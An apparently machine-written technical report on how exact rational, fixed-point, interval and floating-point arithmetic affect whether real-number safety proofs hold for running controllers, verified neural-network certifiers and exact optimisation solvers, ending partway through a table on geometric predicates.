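# Exact, rational and fixed-point arithmetic in provably correct agents

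## Why can a property proved of a program fail when the program runs?

Most programs hold numbers that are not whole in floating point, but they can instead use exact rational, fixed-point or interval arithmetic. The choice matters for provably correct agents, which are programs that choose actions, such as when a car brakes, and have a mathematical proof that those actions keep a stated condition true. These proofs usually treat the program's variables as real numbers, which can have endlessly many digits. The running program uses numbers of limited size, so it often has to replace a true result with a nearby one. This report calls a proof about the idealised program a real-number proof, and calls the step from there to the same property of the running program proof transfer. Without proof transfer, a real-number proof does not show that the running program has the property.

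Real numbers suit these proofs because positions and speeds vary continuously and the laws of algebra hold for real numbers without exception. An algorithm going back to Tarski can also decide whether any formula built from real variables, addition, multiplication and comparison is true, although the computation required can grow doubly exponentially with the number of alternations between "for all" and "there exists". *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes a logic for proving cars, trains and aircraft safe, in which every state assigns a real number to each variable. The theorem prover for this logic, KeYmaera X, can derive the test for a monitor from a finished safety proof. The monitor is a small checked program that tests each proposed action and substitutes a safe one if the test fails. But the test is itself a formula about real numbers,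 and Platzer grants that hardly any actual processor could evaluate it with infinite precision in a reasonable time, if at all.

One of his examples is a bouncing ball. Its monitor checks, among other things, the equation 2g(x⁺ − x) = v² − (v⁺)², where g is gravity, x and v are the height and velocity at one check, and x⁺ and v⁺ are the same quantities at the next. A processor that rounds the two sides separately will often get slightly different numbers, and the monitor would then report a fault in a ball that obeys the model. This false alarm is an error on the safe side, unlike the error in the next example.

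### Ten ticks of 0.1 seconds

Suppose a controller must brake once ten ticks of 0.1 s have passed. It starts a variable t at 0, adds 0.1 at every tick, and brakes if t ≥ 1. In real-number arithmetic, t = 10 × 0.1 = 1 after ten ticks, which proves that the test passes. In 64-bit floating point, t is 0.9999999999999999 after ten ticks, so the test fails and the controller brakes one tick late.

Here is the same program in several formats.

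| Format | Stored tick | t after ten ticks | Is t ≥ 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit floating point | about 0.1 + 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 − 2⁻⁵³ | no |
| 32-bit floating point | about 0.1 + 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 + 2⁻²³ | yes |
| Fixed point, 16 fractional bits, truncated | 6553/65536 | 65530/65536 | no |
| Fixed point, 16 fractional bits, rounded | 6554/65536 | 65540/65536 | yes |
| Interval over the same integers | 6553/65536 to 6554/65536 | 65530/65536 to 65540/65536 | undecided |
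| Exact rational | 1/10 | 1 | yes |
| Integer count of tenths | 1 | 10 | yes (10 ≥ 10) |

A floating-point number is an integer, called the significand, times a power of two. *Floating-point arithmetic* (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2023) defines the significand as having at most p binary digits, where p is 53 in the 64-bit format and 24 in the 32-bit format, and restricts the exponent to a fixed range. Every finite floating-point number is therefore a dyadic rational, a fraction whose denominator is a power of two. Some decimals are dyadic rationals, such as 0.625, or 5/8, the example in the Python documentation's *Floating-Point Arithmetic*, but 0.1 is not, because no power of two is divisible by 5. Goldberg's *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic* explains that 0.1 lies strictly between two floating-point numbers.

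The controller brakes late because of rounding in the additions. The stored tick is slightly too large, so adding ten copies of it exactly would give 1 + 2⁻⁵⁴, and the test would pass. But each sum has to be rounded to 53 binary digits, and from the fifth addition to the tenth the rounding goes down every time. In the 32-bit format, which has less than half the precision, the later roundings go up, and the controller brakes on time. More precision therefore does not ensure that the proved property holds when the program runs, and a successful test in one format is poor evidence about another.

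In fixed-point arithmetic, the programmer chooses a small unit and the program stores whole numbers of that unit. *Rounding* (Zorn, 2021) describes this as a scale factor that all numbers in the system share. With 16 fractional bits the unit is 1/65536, and a tenth of a second is 6553.6 units, so the programmer must either drop the 0.6 or round it up. The additions after that are exact, so the only error is in the constant, and it accumulates at the same rate on every tick. With the truncated tick, the controller brakes on the eleventh tick. With the rounded tick it brakes on the tenth, as it should, but the clock runs fast, and for a threshold of 1638.5 s (about 27 minutes) the test passes one tick early. Whether a fast or a slow clock is dangerous depends on the property, since a fast clock is usually harmless if it applies a brake early but may not be if it releases one early.

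Exact rational arithmetic stores a fraction as a pair of integers of unlimited length, so the tick is 1/10 and ten of them make exactly 1. An integer variable that counts tenths gives the same answer much more simply. Floating point would also work if t counted ticks instead of seconds, because the 64-bit format holds every whole number up to 2⁵³ exactly, enough for more than 28 million years at ten ticks a second. Another solution is to change the tick to a value that binary floating point can represent exactly, and Marché and Ayad recommend 1/8 or 1/16 s in *Drift of a clock using floating-point numbers*. Switching to posits, a newer format that is most precise near 1 and less precise for very large and very small values, would not help by itself, because posits are dyadic rationals too and none of them equals one tenth.

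Interval arithmetic keeps a lower bound, rounded down, and an upper bound, rounded up, so the true value always lies between them. After ten ticks, the bounds in the table lie on either side of 1, so the program can detect that it cannot determine whether t ≥ 1. If the programmer has written "brake unless t is certainly below 1", the controller brakes on the tenth tick.

An error of 2⁻⁵³ s is only about a ten-millionth of a nanosecond, but it matters here because it can change the result of a yes-or-no test. If that delays the response by one tick, a vehicle moving at 30 m/s travels another three metres.

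### Which laws each format keeps

Proofs about real numbers often rely on algebra, usually without comment, as when they replace (a + b) − a with b. In 64-bit floating point, however, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ evaluates to 0. Neighbouring floating-point numbers of that size are 2 apart, so 10¹⁶ + 1 falls exactly halfway between two of them, and the default rule for ties picks the one with the even significand, 10¹⁶. Grouping the same numbers as (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, because the grouping can change the result. Goldberg gives the same example with 10³⁰ and concludes that a programming language is useless for floating-point work if its definition lets compilers ignore parentheses.

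Compilers can also change how a floating-point expression is evaluated. According to Boldo and colleagues, the Fortran standard allows any mathematically equivalent rearrangement that respects the parentheses. C forbids such rearrangement but lets a compiler fuse a multiplication and an addition into one operation that rounds only once. The expression x·x − x·x can then be nonzero, because one product is rounded and the other is not. The source text of a floating-point program therefore does not always determine what the program computes, and a prover has to cover every choice the compiler could make or find a way to rule some of them out.

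The next table sets out which laws survive in which format. The column for dyadic rationals assumes unlimited length, as with exact rationals.

| Law or operation in the proof | Floating point | Fixed point | Dyadic rationals | Exact rationals | Intervals rounded outward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a + b) + c = a + (b + c) | no | yes, barring overflow | yes | yes | bounds may differ, but all contain the true sum |
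| (ab)c = a(bc) | no | no | yes | yes | bounds may differ, but all contain the true product |
| a(b + c) = ab + ac | no | no | yes | yes | no, the right side may be wider |
| a/b stays in the format | not in general | not in general | not in general | yes, for b ≠ 0 | gives bounds if those on b exclude 0 |
| a < b gets the same answer as over the reals | only if a and b carry no harmful error | only if a and b carry no harmful error | yes | yes | same answer or undecided |
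| √a stays in the format | rarely | rarely | rarely | only if a is the square of a rational | gives bounds |
| eᵃ stays in the format | only for a = 0 | only for a = 0 | only for a = 0 | only for a = 0 | gives bounds |

Fixed-point arithmetic satisfies some laws of real arithmetic but not others, because adding integers is exact while multiplying two fractions produces digits that the format must drop. For example, if u is the smallest unit and multiplication truncates, then ½(u + u) is u but ½u + ½u is 0, so distributivity fails. Interval arithmetic loses distributivity for a different reason, which is that it treats repeated occurrences of a variable as if they were independent. If x lies between 1 and 2, it puts x − x between −1 and 1. Boldo and colleagues call this the dependency problem.

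The row on comparison needs the most care. Any of the exact or rounded formats can compare two ordinary stored numbers without error, but the stored numbers may be the wrong ones. Goldberg objects to the common suggestion of treating numbers as equal if they differ by less than some small ε. It is unclear how large ε should be, and a negative and a positive number may count as equal. The relation is also not transitive, since a may be within ε of b and b within ε of c while a and c differ by more than ε. A proof that substitutes equals for equals would fail with such a relation.

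Floating point also has a value called NaN ("not a number"), which results from operations such as 0/0. Comparing NaN with a number using <, ≤, >, ≥ or = always returns false. Over the reals, "t ≥ 1" and "not t < 1" are the same test. But if t became NaN, a controller that brakes when "t ≥ 1" would never brake, while one that brakes when "not t < 1" would brake at once.

Even exact rational arithmetic cannot represent all roots and exponentials, since √2 is irrational and so is eᵃ for any rational a other than 0. Decision code can often avoid computing them. For example, a car with speed v ≥ 0 and braking deceleration b can stop within a distance d if v ≤ √(2bd), which is equivalent to v² ≤ 2bd, a condition that needs only multiplication. Polynomials are likewise enough for the programs in Platzer's logic.

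Floating point offers weaker guarantees for functions such as exponentials, logarithms and sines than for the basic operations. The IEEE 754 standard, which governs floating point on most processors, requires correct rounding for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots, meaning that the computer must return the exact result, rounded once. For the other functions, the standard only recommends this. Boldo and colleagues explain that some 64-bit inputs have a logarithm so close to a halfway point that a program needs about 117 binary digits to see which way to round. No one yet knows how many digits the worst case takes for the sine over the full 64-bit range, so they advise against correct rounding of such functions in critical real-time systems.

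### Three ways for a proof to transfer

A property proved of the model can still hold for the program when some of these laws fail. The proof transfers if the program computes the same values as the model, or bounds that contain those values. It also transfers if the program stays within a proved distance of those values and the property's safety margin (the amount by which a quantity may deviate before the property fails) is larger than that distance.

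Computing the same values as the model is the strongest of these. Every test then takes the same branch as in the model, and every proved property, including equations, holds for the program. The prover has to show that each constant and input has an exact representation, that each operation returns its exact result in the chosen format, and that no number outgrows the space available. For an integer count of tenths, this amounts to a range check. For exact rationals, the first two conditions need almost no proof if the program avoids roots and exponentials, and the third depends on the available memory and time. Some floating-point operations are also exact. By a theorem of Sterbenz that Boldo and colleagues prove in a few lines, a − b is exact whenever a and b are within a factor of two of each other. The theorem covers only the subtraction, so a − b inherits any errors already in a and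 b, and these can be enormous relative to the small difference. Exact arithmetic doesn't correct input errors either. If a speed sensor reads 1% low, the value is still 1% low when the program stores it as a fraction.

Bounds that contain the true value require less precision and give a weaker result. The prover has to show that the bounds on the inputs contain the true inputs and that every operation rounds its lower bound down and its upper bound up. For a − b, the lower bound is the lower bound of a minus the upper bound of b, rounded down, and the upper bound is the upper bound of a minus the lower bound of b, rounded up. The prover also has to show that the program does something safe when its bounds leave a test undecided. Rounding error doesn't need a separate analysis because, as Boldo and colleagues observe, interval code in effect performs that analysis while it runs, in roughly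 twice the time.

The bounds may be too wide to be useful. Boldo and colleagues mention the worst case, an interval from −∞ to +∞, which is correct but gives the controller no information. They also show that a literal interval version of Newton's method for finding roots produces ever wider intervals, although the ordinary version usually converges. With such wide bounds, a controller that brakes whenever they are inconclusive would be safe but would hardly move. Bounds can also prove two quantities different, but they can prove them equal only if each interval has shrunk to a single number, so the bouncing-ball equation above would need restating with some tolerance before a prover could transfer it this way.

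People who keep floating point usually take the third way, a proved distance plus a margin. Analysts derive the distance from a bound on the relative error of each operation. The prover must show that this bound holds for every state the program can reach, that no number overflows, that the bound covers any changes the compiler made to the calculation, and that the property still holds if the quantity is off by that distance. Overflow needs its own check. At x = 2⁴⁰⁰ in the 64-bit format, x²/√(x³ + 1) evaluates to 0 because x³ overflows to infinity, while the true value is about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰.

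The test t ≥ 1 has no margin on the tenth tick, because t is exactly 1 then in the model. Testing t ≥ 0.95 instead puts the threshold halfway between the ninth and tenth ticks, with a margin of 0.05 s on each side. How long that margin is enough depends on how fast the rounding error accumulates. Marché and Ayad worked on a nearly identical program, a C function that adds 0.1 repeatedly in 32-bit floating point. The stored tick is too large by about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, but t does not stay between i × 0.1 and i × (0.1 + 1.5 × 10⁻⁹) after i ticks, because each addition also introduces a rounding error that grows with t and can go either way. Using only automatic provers, they proved that t differs from i × 0.1 by at most i × C, where the constant C depends on how many ticks the clock is to run.

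Marché and Ayad's bound on the drift is 0.004 s for a thousand ticks, well within the margin of 0.05 s. For ten thousand ticks the bound is 0.3 s, which exceeds the margin, and for a million ticks, a little over a day, it is 3906 s, more than an hour. They add that the real drift is much smaller because the errors partly cancel, but the proof can only use the bound. Their proven result therefore includes a limit on running time, and operators do exceed such limits. They note that the Patriot missile battery whose fixed-point clock failed in 1991 had been running for four days, longer than intended.

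Relying on a proof about real numbers can even make a program less accurate. Zorn simulated the Lorenz system, a chaotic model of atmospheric convection whose solution traces two loops. In real arithmetic, a smaller time step should give a more accurate solution. With 14 fractional bits of fixed point, a step of 1/64 reproduced the loops just about adequately, a step of 1/256 was less accurate, and with a step of 1/2048 the loops failed to form. Smaller steps mean more operations and smaller increments, and at some point the added rounding error outweighs the accuracy gained from the finer step.

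Programs that round can still be proved correct. Goldberg argues that the IEEE standard makes this possible by specifying the result of every basic operation, so proofs can rely on those results. The difficulty is the amount of work. Zorn notes that exact real arithmetic and advance error bounds both scale poorly to large computations, which is a reason to keep the part of a program that needs proof transfer small. The proof also has to extend to the machine code. The tool VeriPhy does this for KeYmaera X monitors. Platzer describes it as a chain of proofs in several theorem provers, from the real-number model to code for specific processors.

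The question is more pressing for an agent that modifies itself. Suppose the agent may start a successor, the program it has written to replace itself, only after proving that the successor is safe. If that proof is about real numbers, the agent can reason validly and still start a program that brakes late, as with the ten ticks. Human engineers who make this mistake can test the code, see the late braking and repair it. The agent has to find the mistake before it hands over control, because the successor will then be in charge and may approve its own replacement with a proof that has the same gap. The agent's proof therefore has to include proof transfer, in a form that its own proof checker accepts.

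## What does exact rational arithmetic cost?

Exact rational arithmetic makes a program compute the same values as its real-number model, provided the program only adds, subtracts, multiplies, divides and compares. The drawback is that the numbers can become very long. A 64-bit floating-point number always takes up 64 bits, but a fraction takes as many digits as its exact value needs, and in some loops the number of digits doubles at every step.

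### How a program computes with fractions

A rational-number library stores each value as two integers of unlimited length, a numerator and a positive denominator. It follows the rules of school arithmetic: a/b + c/d = (ad + bc)/bd, a/b × c/d = ac/bd, and dividing by c/d means multiplying by d/c. To test whether a/b < c/d, it checks whether ad < bc.

After each operation, the library divides the numerator and denominator by their greatest common divisor. Euclid's algorithm finds that divisor by repeatedly replacing the larger number with its remainder on division by the smaller one. Without this reduction, the controller that adds 1/10 ten times would end up with 10¹⁰/10¹⁰ instead of 1. Reduction also gives every value a single form, so two fractions are equal only if their numerators and denominators match.

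A proof about real numbers applies unchanged to a program that uses exact rational arithmetic, because every fraction is a real number and each operation returns its exact result. The only further assumptions are that the library is correct and that memory doesn't run out.

Theorems that assert the existence of a number are an exception. The equation x² = 2 has a real solution but no rational one, so a program that searches for an exact solution using fractions will never find it, even though one exists in the real-number model. Safety properties rarely depend on such theorems, since they usually concern every input and every step.

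### How fast the digits grow

Starting from 1/3, a loop that repeatedly replaces x with 4x(1 − x) produces 8/9, 32/81 and 6272/6561. If x = p/3ᵐ, then the next value is 4p(3ᵐ − p)/3²ᵐ. When p is not divisible by 3, neither is the new numerator, so nothing cancels and the exponent of 3 doubles. After n steps the denominator is 3 to the power 2ⁿ. Storing it takes about 1.66 million bits, or 208 kilobytes, at n = 20, 213 megabytes at n = 30, and 218 gigabytes at n = 40.

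If a loop starts with x = 1 and replaces x with (9/10)x at each step, then after n steps x is 9ⁿ/10ⁿ. This fraction never reduces because 9 and 10 have no common factor, so each step adds log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits to the denominator. A control loop that runs 100 times a second takes 360,000 steps in an hour. By then the denominator has about 1.2 million bits, although x has shrunk to about 10⁻¹⁶⁴⁷³, which is too small to affect any physical decision. Many controllers smooth a noisy sensor reading s by replacing x with (9/10)x + (1/10)s, and that denominator grows at the same rate unless the readings happen to produce cancellations.

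| Steps | Denominator of 4x(1 − x), from 1/3 | Denominator of (9/10)x, from 1 | Denominator of x + 1/10, from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,624 bits | 34 bits | at most 4 bits |
| 20 | 1,661,954 bits | 67 bits | at most 4 bits |
| 30 | about 1.7 billion bits | 100 bits | at most 4 bits |
| 360,000 | too many to store | 1,195,895 bits | at most 4 bits |

How quickly the numbers lengthen depends on how the loop uses its previous result. Multiplying the state by itself doubles its length, and multiplying it by a constant fraction adds a fixed number of bits. Summing fractions that share a denominator adds almost nothing, since only the numerator grows, by one bit each time the total doubles. Summing fractions with many different denominators takes more bits. For example, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1000 has a denominator of roughly 1,400 bits.

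### Deadlines, memory and rounding once a cycle

A controller has to finish each cycle before the next one starts. With floating point, engineers can calculate the longest a cycle could take, because a multiplication takes about as long in the millionth cycle as in the first. With exact fractions, the time depends on how long the program has been running and which values it has processed. After an hour, multiplying the state by 9/10 requires processing about 36,500 64-bit machine words instead of one.

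At roughly a nanosecond per word, this loop would take about eleven days to overrun its 10-millisecond cycle. But if every update also needed the greatest common divisor of two long numbers, and the library used Euclid's algorithm, whose running time grows with the square of the numbers' length, the overrun could come after about ten minutes. Either way, the program would pass a short test and fail later, and if it has to brake, a late exact answer is no better than a wrong rounded one. Memory runs out over a similar period, and on a small embedded processor it may run out first, since the numerator and denominator together take up almost 300 kilobytes after an hour.

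The usual remedy is to compute exactly within a cycle and round the state once at the end, for example to the nearest multiple of 2⁻³². This changes the state by at most δ = 2⁻³³. The prover then accounts for one rounding error per cycle instead of one per operation, and the numbers entering the next cycle have a known length.

The effect of the single error depends on the loop. When the loop multiplies x by 9/10, the accumulated error E becomes at most 0.9E + δ, which never exceeds 10δ, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁹, however long the program runs. By contrast, the drift bound Marché and Ayad proved for their clock grows with running time, because nothing in a clock shrinks old errors. In the loop 4x(1 − x), one step can multiply an existing error by as much as 4, so by the eighteenth step the error bound exceeds 1 and is useless for locating x.

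A safety proof may not need to determine x precisely, though. Suppose the property is only that x stays between 0 and 1. In real arithmetic, 4x(1 − x) lies in that range whenever x does. Both 0 and 1 are multiples of 2⁻³², so rounding to the nearest multiple cannot move a number out of the range, and the property holds after any number of cycles. Many safety proofs similarly show that one cycle preserves a condition. The prover then needs to check only that the rounding error in a single cycle cannot break that condition, and can often make the check trivial by choosing the rounding direction, such as rounding the distance to an obstacle down.

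### A verified certifier that ran for nineteen hours

A program that checks neural networks shows how large the cost can get in verified code. An image classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, wrote a program that certifies a classification as robust, which means that no change to the image of size ε or less can alter the chosen class. They wrote and proved it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Dafny's type for real numbers compiles to fractions of unlimited length, so the proof about real numbers applies to the certifier as it runs. (It does not apply to the network, which still runs in floating point.)

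The certifier needs an upper bound L on how fast the gap between two scores can change as the image changes. If the winning score leads every other by more than εL, using the L for that pair, then no change within ε can overturn the result. To get L, the certifier bounds how much each layer of the network can amplify a change. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix M and then replaces negative numbers with 0. The second step cannot amplify a change, and the first can amplify it by at most the spectral norm of M, written ‖M‖. L is the product of these norms for all layers but the last, times the length of the difference between the two classes' rows in the last matrix.

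The spectral norm ‖M‖ can't be computed exactly with a fixed number of additions and multiplications. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is an easy upper bound but too loose. Gram iteration tightens it. Multiplying M by its own transpose gives a matrix MᵀM whose spectral norm is exactly ‖M‖², so the square root of the Frobenius norm of MᵀM is also an upper bound on ‖M‖. The program multiplies the matrix by its own transpose, repeats this on the result for a total of n steps, and then takes n successive square roots of the final Frobenius norm.

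The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) has spectral norm 1.61803. Its Frobenius norm gives an upper bound of 1.7321, which falls to 1.6266 after one iteration and 1.6181 after two. The bound tightens because the Frobenius norm of a matrix of rank r is at most √r times its spectral norm, and repeated square roots bring that factor towards 1. For a matrix of rank 128, the factor is at most about 11.3 at the start and 1.0012 after eleven iterations.

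But each iteration multiplies the matrix by itself, so the number of digits doubles, as it does for 4x(1 − x). Network weights have 24 significant bits, and after twelve doublings an exact entry could need around 100,000 bits. Tobler and colleagues therefore round once per iteration. They divide the matrix by a bound on its Frobenius norm to keep the entries small, then truncate every entry to 16 decimal places. Because the arithmetic before truncation is exact, the program can calculate the matrix of discarded remainders, R, exactly. The norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms, so the norm before truncation is at most ‖T‖ + ‖R‖, where T is the truncated matrix. The program adds a bound on ‖R‖ at each stage as it works back through the square roots, so the final result may be too large but is never too small.

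Computing the bounds on a 2021 laptop took 17 minutes for a network that reads handwritten digits (MNIST), about 20 minutes for one that recognises clothing (Fashion MNIST), and 19 hours for one that classifies small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The difference is mostly due to image size. Each photograph has 3,072 input values, compared with 784 for the other images, and the number of multiplications in each iteration after the first grows with the cube of the number of input values. The photographs therefore need about 60 times as many multiplications in each of those iterations, and 60 times 20 minutes is 20 hours.

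In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) computed the same bounds for the same three networks, but did the matrix multiplications in 64-bit floating point. For columns of length p, a standard theorem limits the rounding error of such a product to about p × 2⁻⁵³ times the squared Frobenius norm, plus a tiny term for numbers near zero. The program checks that nothing has overflowed, calculates this limit and adds it to the running bound, as the earlier certifier does with the digits it cuts off. The remaining calculations use exact fractions, but this work grows only with the square of the matrix size. Murray proved in the theorem prover Rocq that the result never falls below the true norm, but did not verify the Python program that ran the experiments.

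The photograph network took 19.5 seconds. In every layer of the three networks, the relative difference between the floating-point and exact-rational bounds was at most 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹, which is far too small to matter when the bound is already an overestimate.

Exact arithmetic accounts for only part of that 3,500-fold difference. Murray used a newer laptop. He also multiplied M by its transpose in whichever order gives the smaller square matrix, which has the same norm. For the first layer of the photograph network, this gives a matrix with 512 rows instead of 3,072 and takes about 140 times fewer multiplications. The exact version could use the same trick. If its running time is proportional to the number of multiplications, it would take about ten minutes instead of 19 hours, and floating point would be perhaps thirty times faster. That is still a good reason to use floating point for a large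 calculation whose result only has to be a safe upper bound, but not a strong reason to avoid fractions in a calculation that runs once before deployment.

The check that runs for each image is fast. With ten classes, it takes about ten subtractions, multiplications and comparisons, and Tobler and colleagues report a time of about 8 milliseconds, including reading and printing text.

### Exact optimisation solvers

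Planning and scheduling software often has to solve a linear program, which means finding the quantities that minimize a linear function while satisfying a list of linear inequalities. If some of the quantities must be whole numbers, it is a mixed-integer program. Almost all solvers use floating point and accept a solution that violates an inequality by less than a small tolerance, so a plan reported as within budget may be slightly over it.

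Exact linear programming solvers avoid doing most of their work in fractions. *Combining Precision Boosting with LP Iterative Refinement for Exact Linear Optimization* (Eifler, Nicolas-Thouvenin and Gleixner, 2023) cites earlier experience that the simplex method, the standard algorithm, is often prohibitively slow when run entirely in exact arithmetic. The simplex method looks for an optimal solution at a corner of the permitted region, and the inequalities that hold with equality there determine the corner. Floating point often finds the right inequalities even when its numbers are slightly off, so the solver can then solve one system of equations in exact fractions and check that the answer is optimal.

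When the check fails, a solver can continue in two ways. Precision boosting solves the problem again with longer floating-point numbers. Iterative refinement computes the remaining errors exactly, scales them up to form a new linear program, solves that in ordinary floating point, and scales the result back down to correct the original answer. Eifler and colleagues combined the two in the solver SoPlex and tested it on 175 problems for which the first floating-point answer had not been optimal. Refinement alone solved 70, while boosting alone and the combination each solved 170. Boosting alone was slower on the problems that all three methods solved. These figures compare only exact methods, so they don't measure the slowdown relative to floating point. Eifler and colleagues add that solving the final system of equations exactly can become a major bottleneck.

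*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) gives a direct comparison for mixed-integer programs. It describes a release of the solver SCIP that has an exact mode. SCIP repeatedly splits a problem into two smaller ones, such as one with x ≤ 3 and one with x ≥ 4, and discards any whose best possible objective value is worse than that of a solution it already has. The exact mode computes most of these bounds in floating point, rounding in the direction that keeps them valid. It calls the exact linear solver when that fails or at selected points, such as when every whole-number variable has a fixed value.

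The experiments compared SCIP's exact mode with its default mode and with a reduced floating-point mode that lacks the features the exact mode doesn't yet support. Each run had a two-hour limit.

| Mode | Runs solved | Average time on the 153 runs that all three solved | Average number of subproblems on those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 161 | 798 s | 8,463 |
| Floating point, same features | 235 | 223 s | 3,322 |
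| Floating point, default | 342 | 118 s | 1,273 |

On the runs that every mode solved, the exact mode was 3.6 times slower than floating point with the same features and 6.8 times slower than the default. On all runs that at least one mode solved, it was 10.8 times slower than the default. Hojny and colleagues put the current slowdown at around tenfold, with large variation between problems.

Much of the slowdown comes from solving more subproblems rather than from slower arithmetic. The exact mode examined about two and a half times as many subproblems as floating point with the same features, while the time per subproblem, estimated by dividing the averages, was only about 1.4 times longer. Hojny and colleagues give several reasons for the extra subproblems: the exact mode cannot yet use one method of ruling out parts of the problem, it has more trouble finding solutions that satisfy every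 constraint exactly, and it has to close the gap between its best solution and its bound completely. Better algorithms could avoid some of these subproblems. Converting between number formats also takes time. According to *Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis* (2024), whenever exact SCIP tightens a variable's range in floating point, it has to convert the new limit to a fraction and update the exact range, so the technique saves less time than it does in the ordinary solver.

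The extra work of exact arithmetic usually only confirms decisions already made in floating point. In the experiments of *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* (2024), the overwhelming majority of floating-point SCIP's decisions were also correct in exact arithmetic. Problems that had a solution typically had fewer than ten subproblems each that the analysis could not confirm. Problems with no exact solution were more troubling, because the solver could accept a slightly invalid solution and use it to discard other parts of the search. Tightening the tolerance only partly helped. An agent that relies on a solver to establish that no dangerous plan exists would face this second kind of problem, so a high rate of correct decisions would provide little assurance.

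Such an agent would also need a reason to trust the solver's code. Hojny and colleagues consider SCIP too complex to verify formally at present, but its exact mode can write a certificate, a list of simple inferences that a separate program can check. One kind of inference adds up known inequalities with nonnegative weights, another rounds a limit on a whole-number expression to a whole number, and a third combines the two halves of a split. Producing and checking the certificate takes no longer than solving the problem did, and one of the checkers is formally verified. The certificate covers the main search but not the initial simplification of the problem, which still needs separate justification.

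Some problems have no exact solver. SCIP's exact mode handles only linear constraints. The computer-generated proofs in *Automating Idealness Proofs for Binary Programs with Application to Rectangle Packing* (2026) use quadratic constraints, for which no rational solver is yet available, so the paper lists the tolerances of its floating-point solver as a gap in those proofs.

### Square roots, sines and exponentials

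Quadratic constraints are awkward to handle with fractions because the solution may be irrational, such as √2. Exponentials raise the same problem, as do sines, because the sine of a nonzero fraction is never a fraction. A program restricted to exact rationals has to replace such a number with a fraction provably above it, a fraction provably below it, or both.

For square roots, Tobler and colleagues use Heron's method, which replaces a guess r for √x with the average of r and x/r. The square of the new guess exceeds x by ((r − x/r)/2)², which cannot be negative, so every guess after the first is at least √x. Starting from 2, the guesses for √2 are 3/2, 17/12 and 577/408, and the last is too large by about 0.000002. Dividing 2 by it gives a lower bound, 816/577. Each step roughly doubles the number of digits in the fraction, but it also roughly doubles the number of correct digits in the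 approximation, and a few steps are usually enough.

Their program stops once a step changes the guess by no more than 10⁻¹¹, which can make the bound very loose for tiny numbers. On a toy network with weights of about 10⁻³⁸, the true value of L was 2.4 × 10⁻³⁸, but the certifier halved an initial guess of 1 thirty-seven times and returned 7.3 × 10⁻¹². This overestimate is safe, whereas an earlier floating-point certifier by Klas Leino and colleagues returned 0 for the same network and so certified every output as robust against changes of any size.

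Partial sums of the series for sines and exponentials can serve as bounds. For x between 0 and 1, sin x lies between x − x³/6 and x − x³/6 + x⁵/120. At x = 1/2 these bounds are 1840/3840 and 1841/3840. The exponential of −1/10 lies between 5429/6000 and 5430/6000. Adding more terms narrows the gap but makes the fractions longer.

With such replacements the program no longer computes the same values as the model, so the prover has to show that each approximation errs in the safe direction. For example, the program needs an upper bound on stopping distance and a lower bound on tyre grip. The arithmetic on the bounds is still exact, so the approximations are the only source of error.

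### Decision code where exact fractions are cheap

A lot of safety-critical code never produces long numbers. Counters are whole numbers, and 64 bits are enough for any count a machine will reach. A budget adds amounts that share a denominator, such as hundredths of a dollar, so the denominator never grows. Adding a million entries of similar size lengthens the numerator by at most 20 bits. With exact arithmetic, a proof that spending never exceeds the limit applies directly to the running program.

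Similarly, a program can test whether at least two thirds of a group of redundant computers agree by checking whether three times the number in favour is at least twice the total. Floating point can give the wrong result when votes are weighted. If voters with weights of 0.1 and 0.7 support a motion that needs 0.8, their total in 64-bit floating point is 0.7999999999999999 and the motion fails. With fractions, the total is exactly 4/5 and the motion passes.

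Short threshold tests can use fractions even when the inputs have unrelated denominators. The braking condition v² ≤ 2bd, with v = p/q, b = r/s and d = t/w, becomes p²sw ≤ 2rtq² after multiplying out the denominators. If all six integers have at most 16 bits, the left side has at most 64 bits and the right side at most 65. These limits are known before the program runs, so the prover can bound the time and memory with a simple range check. The program doesn't need to find a greatest common divisor, because it keeps only the yes-or-no result and carries no digits into the next cycle.

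## Can a program be exact only when a decision is close?

To evaluate a test such as v² ≤ 2bd, a program needs only the sign of 2bd − v². Floating point gives the right sign whenever the result is farther from zero than the rounding error. A program can therefore calculate in floating point first and use exact arithmetic only if the result is too close to zero. Geometric software has worked this way since the 1990s.

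### Which side of the line?

Geometric programs often test whether a point c lies to the left of the line from a to b, and a vehicle could use the same test to check that it is on the permitted side of a boundary. The test computes the sign of (a₁ − c₁)(b₂ − c₂) − (a₂ − c₂)(b₁ − c₁), where the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the x and y coordinates. The expression is positive if c is to the left of the line, negative if it is to the right, and zero if it is on the line.

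A floating-point filter computes this expression together with an upper bound on its rounding error. If the absolute value of the result exceeds the bound, its sign must be right and the program accepts it. Otherwise the program recomputes the expression with more precision. Each of the two products involves three roundings, one for each subtraction and one for the multiplication, and each rounding changes the result by at most one part in 2⁵³. *Robust Adaptive Floating-Point Geometric Predicates* (Shewchuk, 1996) therefore uses a bound of slightly more than 3 × 2⁻⁵³ times the sum of the absolute values of the two products.

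Suppose a is (100,000,000, 99,999,999) and b is (100,000,001, 100,000,000). The table shows the test for two positions of c.

| | c = (0, 1000) | c = (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| First product | 9,999,900,000,000,000 | 10,000,000,000,000,000 |
| Second product, exact | 9,999,899,999,998,999 | 9,999,999,999,999,999 |
| Second product, rounded | 9,999,899,999,999,000 | 10,000,000,000,000,000 |
| Difference in floating point | 1000 | 0 |
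| Error bound | about 6.7 | about 6.7 |
| True difference | 1001 | 1 |

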